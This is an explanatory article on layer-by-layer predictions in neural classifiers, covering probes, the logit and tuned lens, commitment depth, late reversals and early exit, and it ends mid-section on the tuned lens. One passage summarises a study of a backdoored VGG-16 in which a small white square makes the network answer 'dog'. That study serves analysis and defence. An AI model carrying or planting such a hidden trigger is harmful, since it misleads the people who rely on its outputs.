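# How a neural classifier's answer changes from layer to layer: early commitment and late reversal

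## What a layer-by-layer decision is and how it is recorded

A neural classifier is a network of numerical operations, arranged in layers, that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might match a photograph to an animal, a row of a table to a diagnosis, or a multiple-choice question to a letter from A to D. Normally only the last layer's answer is used, but researchers can also extract provisional answers from earlier layers, and these often differ from the final one. For some inputs, the final class appears after a few layers, while for others the class changes close to the end, sometimes after an earlier layer had it right. Studying these changes can help explain how much computation an input needs and why networks make mistakes. Much of the literature is about when a network "decides", but that word is used loosely for several different measurements.

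### From input to answer

A *forward pass* is one run of an input through the network. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, called the *hidden state* at that layer. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) write the pass for an input x as nested functions, F_final(F_M(… F_1(x))), where F_1 to F_M are the internal layers and F_final is the classifier at the end.

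That last step gives each class a raw score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

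In most current networks, a layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives the update as h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)), where F(h(ℓ)) is what the layer computes from the old state h(ℓ). The path that carries the old state forward unchanged is a *residual connection*. Transformers, the networks behind language models, make two such additions per layer (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026). First, an attention step adds information from other positions in the text, and then a small feed-forward network adds its own output.

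The final state is therefore a running sum, and with a linear output layer the lead of one class over another is a running sum too. Suppose cat leads dog by 1 after the first layer, and the next five layers contribute +1, +0.5, −3, −0.5 and −0.5. The lead then runs 1, 2, 2.5, −0.5, −1, −1.5, which reads as cat for three layers and dog for three. No layer erased the earlier support for cat; the fourth simply outweighed it. (The sketch ignores the rescaling that most transformers apply just before the output layer.)

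A language model is a kind of classifier because, at the last position of a prompt, it gives a logit to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Comparing the logits of only a few tokens makes it a classifier with a few classes. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models questions with four options each and compared the logits of A, B, C and D, so guessing would score 25%. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) used 2,256 factual questions without listed options. These questions share 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages and sports), which serve as the classes. Rana also measures depth as a share of the model's layers, which puts a 16-layer and a 42-layer model on the same scale.

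### Every intermediate answer depends on a readout

An ordinary network produces one prediction per input. The hidden state at an intermediate layer is only a list of numbers, so getting a prediction from it requires a rule, called a *readout*, that maps the state to a class. Researchers can train a linear probe (a single linear layer fitted to the frozen network's states), find the training examples with the nearest states, or reuse the model's own output layer, either directly (the logit lens) or after a small trained correction to the state (the tuned lens). *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the logit lens on an image classifier, applying the final layer and then softmax to intermediate states to get class probabilities at every layer.

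Two readouts can disagree about the same state without either being faulty. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that a probe learns from the labels which direction in the state separates the answers, whereas the model's output layer can use only the difference between its two rows of weights for those answers. For example, if the state is (3, −1), a probe that has learned to associate a positive first number with cats returns cat. If the output layer's cat-minus-dog difference depends only on the second number, and a negative value favors dog, the output layer returns dog, even though the first number, which it does not use, contains the information about the cat.

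Even at the end of the network, a wrong answer does not prove that the logits have lost the information needed for the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample, shown here with animals instead of abstract labels. Suppose the dog logit is always 0, and the cat logit is −1 for cats and −2 for dogs. The model always answers dog, so it gets every cat wrong. A probe on the hidden state gets every cat right. The output layer has not destroyed this information, because a rule that answers cat whenever the cat logit exceeds −1.5 is also right every time. In the paper's notation, H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ), which means that uncertainty about the correct label Z can only grow or stay the same from the state R to the logits S to the chosen answer Ẑ. In the counterexample, the information is lost only in the last step, when the model picks the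 largest logit.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) permuted the letters and contents of multiple-choice options and found support for a two-stage process, in which a model first selects an option's content and then attaches the matching letter. A readout that compares only letters could therefore record the decision at a later layer than the one where the model chose the content.

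### Four images of cats

Suppose a six-layer network classifies four photographs of cats, and a readout predicts a class for each photograph at every layer. The prediction at the sixth layer is the network's actual output. The sequence of predictions for one photograph is its *prediction path*.

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (output) | Commitment layer | First stable layer (k = 2) |
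|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | 1 | 1 |

The *commitment layer* is the earliest layer where the readout matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced this idea for image networks as "prediction depth". *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for tabular models and calls it "stabilization depth". The *first stable layer* is the first layer whose prediction stays the same for the next k layers, even if it changes later. *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, follows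 this second approach.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they differ widely on images 2 and 3. The network settled both images at layer 1 under the first-stable rule, but under the commitment rule it settled image 2 at layer 4 and image 3 at layer 5, because the early run of identical readings did not last. Neither rule uses the true label, so an answer can be early and stable but wrong. Image 4, for example, settles at layer 1 under both rules and is wrong at every layer. Baldock and colleagues also considered measuring against the true class instead of the predicted one. Images 1 and 3 would then settle at layers 2 and 5, and images 2 and 4 would never settle.

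The window k also makes a large difference. With k = 4, images 2 and 3 have no run long enough to qualify, and the usual convention assigns such cases to the last layer. The average first stable layer of the four images then rises from 1.25 to 3.75, although the readings are unchanged. The choice of k matters in real networks too. *When Do Models Actually Decide?* attached linear probes at twelve points, numbered 0 to 11, along image classifiers of the ResNet family (networks with residual connections). The mean decision point was between 2.6 and 4.1 at k = 1 and between 9.0 and 10.0 at k = 4. Some of that rise comes from the convention about unstable images, so the larger figures are not evidence that most images need nearly the whole network.

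One can identify a first stable layer while the pass is still running, k layers after it occurs. Gong and colleagues point out that the commitment layer can only be identified in retrospect, because it depends on the final answer and on every reading in between. Anyone who wants to stop a network early therefore has to guess where the commitment layer is.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal use another definition, which applies to a whole dataset. At each layer, they rank the logit of the model's eventual answer among the four options, then average this rank over all the questions. Their "hard decision layer" is the layer at which the average rank improves most from the previous layer. It need not be the layer at which any particular question settles. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.97 just after the hard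 decision layer, where 1 would mean that it already led on every question. A similar rule would not identify a single layer for the cat images, because the number that already show their final answer goes 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, rising equally at layers 2, 4 and 5.

Judging whether a change did harm or good requires the true label. In a *late reversal*, a correct intermediate prediction becomes wrong by the last layer, as in image 2. In a *late correction*, a wrong intermediate prediction becomes right by the last layer, as in image 3. Kaya and colleagues call late reversal the destructive effect of "overthinking". They use overthinking more broadly for any input with an intermediate prediction that is already correct. This includes images 1 and 3, where the extra layers only waste computation.

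How often either event occurs depends on which layer one compares with the output. Gong and colleagues fix layer 9 of a 24-layer model and compute two rates: "Retain", the share of predictions correct at layer 9 that are still correct at the end, and "Rescue", the share of predictions wrong at layer 9 that end up correct. One minus Retain is the rate of late reversal, and Rescue is the rate of late correction. If a is the accuracy at the comparison layer, then

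final accuracy = a × Retain + (1 − a) × Rescue.

With layer 3 as the comparison layer, the cat images have a = 0.5, Retain = 0.5 and Rescue = 0.5. The second half of the network changed two of the four answers, but the accuracy figures don't show this because accuracy is 50% both at layer 3 and at the output. The same equation explains a result in Gong and colleagues' data. Rows close to examples of another class gain more accuracy from the later layers than clear-cut rows do, even though the later layers rescue a smaller share of their errors, because these rows have more errors to rescue.

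### Readable, settled, used

Given a prediction path, we can ask three separate questions about a layer: whether the answer can be read there, whether it has stopped changing, and whether later layers use it.

Readability can refer to the correct answer or to the answer the model will give. Rana tests for the model's answer by averaging the states of all training questions to which a model gave the same answer, then checking whether a new question's state is closest to the average for the answer the model gives to that question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions that pass this test jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Averages built from the correct answers work less well, as expected if the state reflects the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

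An answer that can be read at one layer may still change in later layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the tuned lens to follow yes/no answers about photographs and counted the flips between consecutive layers. Answers fluctuated considerably through the early and middle layers, and they flipped more often when the images were noisier or the objects less prominent. Hidden states can also keep changing after the predicted class has settled. Gong and colleagues found that when a row's predicted class was stable by layer 9, its hidden states still changed substantially in later layers and reorganised markedly near the output.

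Use is the hardest of the three to establish, because a state can contain information that plays no part in the result. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that three properties of a bracket sequence could be read from small transformers: nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and which bracket was on top of the stack of open ones. Deleting the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the top bracket made performance collapse. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, swapping some middle-layer states flips the prediction even though probes recover little about the count from them.

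Each kind of experiment bears on one of these questions more than on the others. Probes, nearest-neighbour lookups and the logit lens test whether an answer is readable. A probe also learns from its own training, so it needs controls such as the random features on which *Learning to Read Out* found accuracy near chance. Comparing the same readout across layers, input by input, tests whether the answer has settled. Studies that predict errors from the path across layers, or build inputs with two plausible answers, mostly add to this evidence. To test whether later layers use the answer, researchers have to intervene by removing a layer, or by replacing a hidden state with one from another run (patching), and then let the remaining layers continue. Rana did something close to this by shifting the states of wrongly answered questions toward the average for the right answer. At 90% of depth,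 the shift corrected 83% to 97% of the errors, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Before the layer where answers became readable, it corrected at most 1%. Early exit, which returns an intermediate prediction and skips the remaining layers, mainly tests readability. High accuracy at an exit shows that the readout there is good enough to act on, but not what the skipped layers would have done with the answer.

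## Small classifiers attached to the layers of image networks

The most common way to read an intermediate layer of an image network is to train a small classifier on its hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these classifiers "probes" and trained them independently of the network, so that the training did not change the network itself. They found that linear probes separate the classes better at each deeper layer. This result describes average accuracy, which can rise at every layer even while many individual images go from right to wrong, as long as more images go from wrong to right.

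### Building the readout

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded at each location. After the first of its four stages, the 50-layer network ResNet-50 holds 256 maps of 56 × 56 numbers, or about 803,000 numbers per image. A linear layer connecting all these numbers to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would need about 803 million weights.

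Researchers therefore shrink the maps first, which is called *pooling*. Average pooling replaces each region of a map with its mean, while max pooling keeps the largest number. A region containing 8, 0, 0 and 0 becomes 2 with average pooling and 8 with max pooling. Averaging each whole map into one number leaves 256 numbers per image but discards where in the image the filter responded. Reducing each map to a 4 × 4 grid of averages keeps a rough layout but leaves 4,096 numbers.

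The choice of pooling affects how much a layer appears to contain. *Impatient DNNs* (Amthor, Rodner and Denzler, 2016) compared the options on photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, with about 80 training images per kind. Without pooling, the early classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly but did only moderately well on new ones. Averaging each map into one number helped, and pooling to a 4 × 4 grid helped more. Kaya and colleagues also pool to 4 × 4, but they use α × maximum + (1 − α) × mean for each region and learn α during training. Their added classifiers made a network at most about three times larger, compared with up to 18 times larger without pooling.

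After pooling comes a single linear layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the pooled numbers plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Kaya and colleagues did this in two ways. In the frozen version, they changed only the added classifiers. In the joint version, they trained the whole network from scratch on

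total loss = L_final + τ₁L₁ + … + τ₆L₆,

where L₁ to L₆ are the losses of six internal classifiers. Each weight τ starts at 0.01 and grows to that classifier's share of the full computing cost, so late classifiers count for more.

Joint training makes early answers much more accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the best internal classifier of a Wide ResNet reached 54.6% accuracy with frozen weights and 62.2% with joint training, compared with 60.3% for the original network. Amthor and colleagues found that joint training beat separately trained classifiers by almost 10% on the indoor scenes when early predictions mattered most. But a jointly trained network has been trained to answer early, so its prediction paths don't show how an ordinary network behaves. Studying an ordinary network requires freezing its weights and accepting less accurate internal classifiers.

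Baldock and colleagues used nearest neighbours instead of a trained classifier. They stored the hidden states of all training images at a layer, found the 30 closest to the state of the image in question, and took the most common label among them. They had considered logistic regression, a linear classifier, but it already classified every training image in CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) correctly after the first convolution of VGG-16, so every training image would have seemed to commit at the first layer. The perfect fit was probably due to the flexibility of the linear classifier rather than the network's processing. The first convolution turns a 32 × 32 image into 64 maps, or 65,536 numbers, and with more numbers per image than there are images, a linear rule can fit almost any set of labels.

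Nearest-neighbour classifiers cannot fit labels in this way, but they compare whole states, so they can miss a class difference that lies along only a few directions, which a linear probe could find. In VGG-16, they were less accurate than logistic regression until the classes had formed separate clusters.

### Images that were right before the last layer

Kaya and colleagues applied the word "overthinking", which earlier work had used for whole networks, to single inputs. They attached six internal classifiers to each of four convolutional networks: VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and MobileNet. They placed the classifiers near the points where a network has completed 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its arithmetic. Their main example is a frozen VGG-16 that classifies 59% of Tiny ImageNet test images correctly. The table shows what share of all test images first received the right answer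 at each point.

| Readout | Share of full cost | First correct here | Of these, wrong at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 15% | 24% | 3% |
| Classifier 2 | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Classifier 3 | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| Classifier 4 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Classifier 5 | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| Classifier 6 | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Output | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Never correct | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose that each image could leave the network at its first correct readout. The average cost would be

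0.24 × 15% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.14 × 45% + 0.06 × 60% + 0.08 × 75% + 0.04 × 90% + 0.29 × 100% ≈ 57%

of a full pass, a saving of 43%. The 29% in the last term pay full price because only the output gets them right, or nothing does. Across the four networks, the ideal saving was 73% on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph in 100 classes) and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. These are ceilings, because the stopping rule needs to know the correct label.

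The last column adds up to 41%, the share of images that the network got wrong at the output. This includes 25% of all images that were wrong at every readout and 16% that were late reversals. At least one readout was therefore correct for 75% of images, 16 points more than the network's accuracy. An image that classifier 1 got right ended up wrong about one time in eight, compared with about three times in eight for an image that first came right at classifier 5.

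### How many reversals would chance produce?

Counting an image if any layer gets it right gives it six chances to count. Suppose there are two classes and all six internal readouts guess independently at random. The probability that all six are wrong is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. So 98% of the images that the network finally gets wrong would have been classified correctly by at least one readout, even though no layer contained any information about the class. With m equally likely classes and n readouts, the share is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ.

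The next table compares that formula with Kaya and colleagues' results. The second column gives the average error rate of their four networks, and the last column is only an illustration.

| Dataset | Average error | Late reversals | Reversals as a share of errors | Six blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 7.5% | 4% | about 53% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 30% | 13% | about 43% | 6% |
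| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 42% | 14% | about 33% | 3% |

The paper's main result is that reversals account for up to about half of a network's errors. The share is highest on the dataset with the fewest classes, where random guessing would produce nearly as many reversals. On the other two datasets, reversals are far more common than guessing would produce, so the internal classifiers must have had information about many of these images.

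Blind guessing among all the classes is an easy baseline to beat, since even a poor classifier usually rules out many of them. Six independent guesses among 12 or 13 plausible classes would already reproduce the 39% of errors (16 of 41) that were reversals in VGG-16. Another baseline assumes that the classifiers keep their measured accuracies but make their errors independently. Classifiers 1 and 6 were right on 24% and 59.3% of images, so at least one of them would then have been right on 69% of the images that the network finally got wrong, well above the observed 39%. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, which lowers the share. The observed figure therefore looks high or low depending on the baseline, and Kaya and colleagues report none.

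Picking one layer and counting late corrections as well as late reversals partly fixes this problem. In the two-class guessing game, 25% of all images go from right to wrong between any chosen layer and the output, and 25% go from wrong to right, so the apparent harm disappears. The first table has enough data to make the same comparison for classifier 1 of VGG-16. Out of every 100 images, classifier 1 got 24 right, and the output got 3 of those wrong. The output got 59 right in total, so the later layers corrected 38, more than twelve for each reversal.

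Near the end of the network, however, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% at classifier 6 to 58.6% at the output. The output correctly classified the 4% of images that every internal classifier got wrong, so it must also have misclassified at least 4.7% that classifier 6 got right. The last tenth of the computation therefore changed the answer for at least one image in twelve from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

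Some of this switching may come from the readouts, because two classifiers trained separately on the same states will disagree about close cases. To get a baseline for this chance disagreement, one could train several classifiers on a single layer from different random starts and count how often one is right where another is wrong. Only a reversal rate above that baseline would be evidence that the later layers caused some of the reversals.

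Chance may also explain some or all of the 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only classifier 1 got right. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up confusing details in these images. In one of them, the exposed tip of a banana apparently led the output to answer ice cream. A heat map of influential regions fits that explanation, since classifier 1 relied on the banana's overall shape and the output on fine detail. But all the other readouts were wrong on about 2,500 of the 10,000 test images. A blind guess among 200 classes would be right on about 13 of those, and a guess among 55 plausible classes would be right on about 46.

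An attack provides better evidence of real reversal. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour planted during training. The network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but when a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner, it answered "dog" 98% of the time. On images with the square, accuracy was 87% at classifier 4, 76% at classifier 5, 38% at classifier 6 and 12% at the output. Chance cannot produce a fall of that size toward a single known class. It is less certain that the early layers ignored the square. If the internal classifiers were trained only on clean images, they would not have learned to use information about the square, even where the hidden state contained it.

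### Disagreement between layers as a warning

Disagreements between the internal classifiers and the output can help to predict errors. Kaya and colleagues measure them with a *confusion score*. For each internal classifier, they add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the output's. If the output gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and classifier 3 gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the difference is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. To get the score, they sum these differences over the six classifiers, subtract the average total for the training images and divide by the standard deviation of those training totals.

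For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the mean confusion score was −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. The network's confidence (its highest output probability) averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, a smaller gap relative to its spread. Of 4,135 errors, 228 had a lower confusion score than the average right answer, while 980 had higher confidence than the average right answer. These counts favour confusion as a way to detect errors, but the comparison is not matched, because the two cut-offs may flag different numbers of right answers. Confusion is also high for images that the late layers correct, because their early predictions differ from the output. Newer error detectors use more information about how predictions change across layers.

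A network can also stop early once a classifier is confident enough. Under Kaya and colleagues' rule, it stops at the first classifier whose highest probability exceeds a threshold. If none does, it returns the most confident prediction from any classifier. On the backdoored network, a threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy on images with the white square from 12% to 84%. On ordinary images, the computation saved depended heavily on joint training. With at most half the usual computation, VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 scored 68.9% with its weights frozen and 72.5% with joint training, compared with 70.9% for the original network. For the Wide ResNet, the figures were 66.5% and 74.7%, compared with 75.1%.

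Early exits recovered very little of the accuracy that seemed to be lost to reversals. The paper's reported improvement of up to 8% is a relative gain, from 58.6% to 63.4%, in a jointly trained VGG-16. With frozen weights, the same network on Tiny ImageNet reached 60.4% at best, recovering 1.8 of the 16 points apparently lost to reversals. Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, the best result with frozen weights ranged from 0.2 points below the original network's accuracy to 2.7 points above it.

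Kaya and colleagues found that correct predictions that were later reversed had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the network did not stop at an early exit for these images. The low confidence also suggests that many reversals began as weak preferences among several candidates, where a correct answer is partly luck.

### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues followed the predicted class instead of the correct one. They used nearest-neighbour readouts to find each image's commitment layer, which they called its prediction depth, counting the raw image as layer 0. They measured it in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a plain seven-layer network, on four image datasets. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the training data. Each image was left out of training for about 25 of these networks,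 so they could compare its depth in those networks with its depth in the ones that had trained on it.

Networks more often classified images with a small prediction depth correctly. Networks trained on different subsets, from different random starts, also tended to give these images the same answer. For each image, Baldock and colleagues took the most common answer across networks and computed the share of networks that gave it. The lowest share at each depth falls roughly linearly as depth increases, whether or not the common answer is correct. Early commitment therefore suggests that similar networks would agree on an answer. That answer is usually right, but for some images the networks all commit early to the same wrong answer.

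Baldock and colleagues also applied the commitment rule to training time, finding the first training step from which a network's answer to an image no longer changes. On average, networks learn images with a lower prediction depth earlier in training.

Another experiment trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels replaced by random ones, until the network had learned many of the random labels. At the early layers, a readout based on a mislabelled image's nearest neighbours still gave the original class. The readout switched to the random label only at later layers. This is probably because the early layers place a cat labelled as a truck near other cats, most of which kept their correct label, while the late layers group images by the labels the network memorised. A reversal from the true class to a false one can therefore result from bad training labels rather than from a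 confusing detail in the picture.

Training also affects the depth at which answers settle. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, images with a greater prediction depth tended to have a smaller gap between the top two logits (a correlation of −0.70 on a log scale). Baldock and colleagues then trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer, using very small training steps and a loss under which an image stops affecting training once it is classified correctly. The average gap fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the two classes formed clusters only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so it is hard to attribute the late clustering to the smaller gap alone.

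Baldock and colleagues found late reversal in images for which a network commits to an answer late if it has not trained on them but early if it has. They call these images "ambiguous without their label"; ostriches in the bird class are an example. On the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour readout at layer 4 of ResNet-18 was right 98% of the time, but the network's output was right only 25% of the time.

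The selection of those images explains much of the gap. A late commitment means earlier readouts disagreed with the final answer. An early commitment after training means the image lies close to others of its true class, which nobody can check without the true label. The selection therefore favours images with a right early answer and a wrong final one. It also covers only 0.2% of the 50,000 images, so correcting all the affected ones would add about 0.15 points to overall accuracy. The experiment shows that strong reversals exist in ResNet-18, but not how common they are.

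Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, found similar cases without selecting on training depth. They built a visual tool to examine a VGG-16 that scores 89.9% on CIFAR-10, and compared its prediction depths with the judgments of about 50 people per image. In one group of images whose neighbours disagreed with the network's answer at every layer, many cats had other cats as their inner-layer neighbours. They also found early errors on pictures that people consider easy, such as a truck without a cabin that the network classified as a ship almost from the start. They present these cases as examples they came across while exploring, and do not count them.

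### What the early deciders had decided

*When Do Models Actually Decide?* attaches linear probes at 12 points in unmodified networks trained on ImageNet. Points 0 and 1 are at the start of the network, points 2 to 10 are spread over its four stages, and point 11 follows the final pooling step. Average pooling reduces each feature map to one number before it reaches the probe. Each probe was trained on 35,000 images, about 35 per class. The paper counts an image as decided at its first stable layer, usually with k = 2.

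Under this rule the images fall into two clusters. In ResNet-50, 38.6% decided at points 0 to 3. Another 23.5% decided at point 9, and 17.6% never became stable, which by convention puts them at point 11. The mean of 5.51 lies between the clusters and describes few images. For ResNet-101 the early share was 33.3%. (The abstract of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* gives 39–43% for the two deeper ResNets, which does not match the tables in the supplement.)

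The supplement's tables show that almost all the predictions that stabilized in the first few layers were wrong, which rules out the conclusion that a third of ImageNet needs only those layers. At points 0 to 3 of ResNet-50, between 93% and 98% of the stable predictions were wrong. Weighted by the number of images at each point, only about 3% of these early predictions were correct. The results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 are similar.

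Most of them had not settled on the network's eventual answer either. On average, a ResNet-50 image first received its final prediction at point 9.07, and its prediction changed 6.6 times over the 11 steps between points. About 58% of images became stable before point 8, and the stable answer was right for 7% of them. Combining the tables suggests that roughly 65% of these images must have been right by the end for the final probe to reach its overall accuracy of about 74%. Most of the early decisions the study records were wrong answers that lasted for three readings and that later layers corrected.

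The network may not have decided anything about the class at these early layers. A probe that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has an average loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, and the ResNet-50 probes at points 1 and 3 scored 6.78 and 6.79. They did little better than a uniform guess, but one class always has the highest probability, even if only slightly. Neighbouring probes also receive similar inputs. Points 0 and 1 lie on either side of a pooling step and share the same 64 filters. Both probes might, for example, associate mostly green pictures with the same kind of frog, and so agree on a great many pictures. This example is a guess, but some shared surface property would explain why the early predictions repeat far more often than independent guesses would and are still nearly always wrong.

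The sensitivity to k has a related explanation. A prediction has to repeat k times before the network ends, so a larger k prevents a stable run from starting in more of the last layers. The last column of the table gives the supplement's averages for ResNet-50 without the never-stable images.

| k | Latest point that can qualify | Never stable | Reported mean | Mean without never-stable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
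| 1 | 10 | 0.5% | 2.86 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.6% | 5.51 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 63.0% | 7.84 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 79.0% | 9.10 | 2.0 |

Images that still qualify under the stricter rule, k = 4, do so earlier than at k = 2, because an image whose answer first appears at point 9 can no longer qualify. The stricter rule therefore only appears to push decisions toward the end of the network.

The convention also accounts for most of the difference between the means for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The supplement attributes ResNet-18's later mean (7.40 at k = 2) to its limited capacity. Without the never-stable images, which make up 44% in ResNet-18, the means are 4.6 for ResNet-18 and 4.3 for ResNet-50. ResNet-18's predictions are less stable from point to point, but its stable predictions start only slightly later than ResNet-50's.

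For newer designs, a machine-written summary of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* reports that decisions become stable at a mean depth of 4.98 in ViT-B/16, an image transformer, and 9.51 in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. These means include images whose decisions never became stable, which were 7% of images for ViT and 62% for ConvNeXt. Without those images, the means are about 4.5 and 7, which is still a real difference. However, 53% of ViT's decisions and 30% of ConvNeXt's were wrong when they became stable.

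The study's early-exit test confirms that a repeated prediction is a poor reason to stop early. When ResNet-50 returned the first prediction that was stable at k = 2, the time per image fell from 49.5 to 28.7 milliseconds, but accuracy fell from 76.2% to 34.7%. A confidence-based rule that kept at least 95% of the full network's accuracy scored 73.7%, but it cut the time per image by less than 1%. Even a perfect rule, given the correct labels, would have found a stable correct answer before point 9 for only 7.5% of images.

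That last figure is hard to reconcile with Kaya and colleagues' results, where 59% of Tiny ImageNet images had been classified correctly at least once by 60% of the computation. Requiring a stable answer is stricter than requiring one correct answer, and 1,000 classes are harder than 200, but the readouts also differ. According to the summary, probe accuracy in ResNet-50 rises only from 0.6% at point 0 to 4.9% at point 8, after three of the four stages, then reaches 46.7% at point 9. In Kaya and colleagues' frozen ResNet-56, the classifier at 60% of the computation already came close to 80–90% of the full network's accuracy. Their classifiers kept a 4 × 4 layout and learned from 500 images per class, while the ImageNet probes had no layout and learned from 35 images per class.

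The ImageNet probes seem to have been poorly fitted even where they worked. At point 9 of ResNet-50, confidence and accuracy differed by 42 percentage points on average, and making the probabilities much sharper fixed this. The leap at point 9 therefore shows that the class is readable by that point in ResNet-50, but a probe with more training images and a 4 × 4 grid could well find it earlier.

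## Intermediate layers read through the model's own output layer

A trained probe's own weaknesses affect the reading, as happened with the poorly fitted ImageNet probes. Researchers can avoid this by passing the intermediate state through the model's own output layer, which needs no extra training. The method requires states of the same length at every layer. Most convolutional networks don't meet this requirement. ResNet-50, for example, has 256 feature maps after its first stage and 2,048 after its last. Transformers do meet it because each layer adds to a vector of fixed length, so most work with this method concerns language models and other transformers.

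### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020, after finding that the readings from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, moved fairly steadily toward the final prediction from layer to layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues derive the method from the running sum that forms the final state. After layer ℓ, the remaining layers add their updates to the state h(ℓ), and the model returns

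softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ) + later updates)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W is the output matrix, with one row of weights per class. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ))).

Suppose an intermediate state is (5, 1, 5, 1). Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, 3, and divides by the standard deviation, 2, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1). It then applies a learned scale and shift, which this example omits. Let the output matrix have the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) for cat, (1, 0, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 1, 1) for fox. The dot product of each row with the normalised state gives logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, so the reading at this layer is cat. In a language model, the matrix has one row per token.

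Residual connections make this sensible. They carry h(ℓ) forward unchanged, so if the later layers added nothing, the reading would be exactly the model's output. But training only rewards the model for its final output, so an early layer may store information where the output matrix doesn't use it. In the example, all three rows have a zero in second place. An early layer could record strong evidence for a fox in the second number, and a later layer could copy it to the fourth, which the fox row uses. The logit lens would not show this evidence until it was copied.

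The logit lens leaves out the later layers' updates, which causes a different problem if those updates are large and similar for every input. The network can depend on a late layer to add the same correction each time, and the logit lens decodes the intermediate state without that correction.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly released language models, the top reading was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the reading would be "the" instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings for their sample text were not interpretable before layer 21.

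They also measured whether the lens favours some tokens in general. For each token, they averaged the lens's probability over many texts and did the same for the model's final output, then compared the two sets of averages using the *KL divergence*. This takes the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the lens's for each token, weights it by the model's probability, and adds up the results. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the lens gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.74 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

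A bias of that size can create false reversals. If the lens gives a token too much probability at every early layer, the prediction path will show a switch from that token to another at a later layer, whatever the input was.

The tuned lens corrects the state before reading it:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b).

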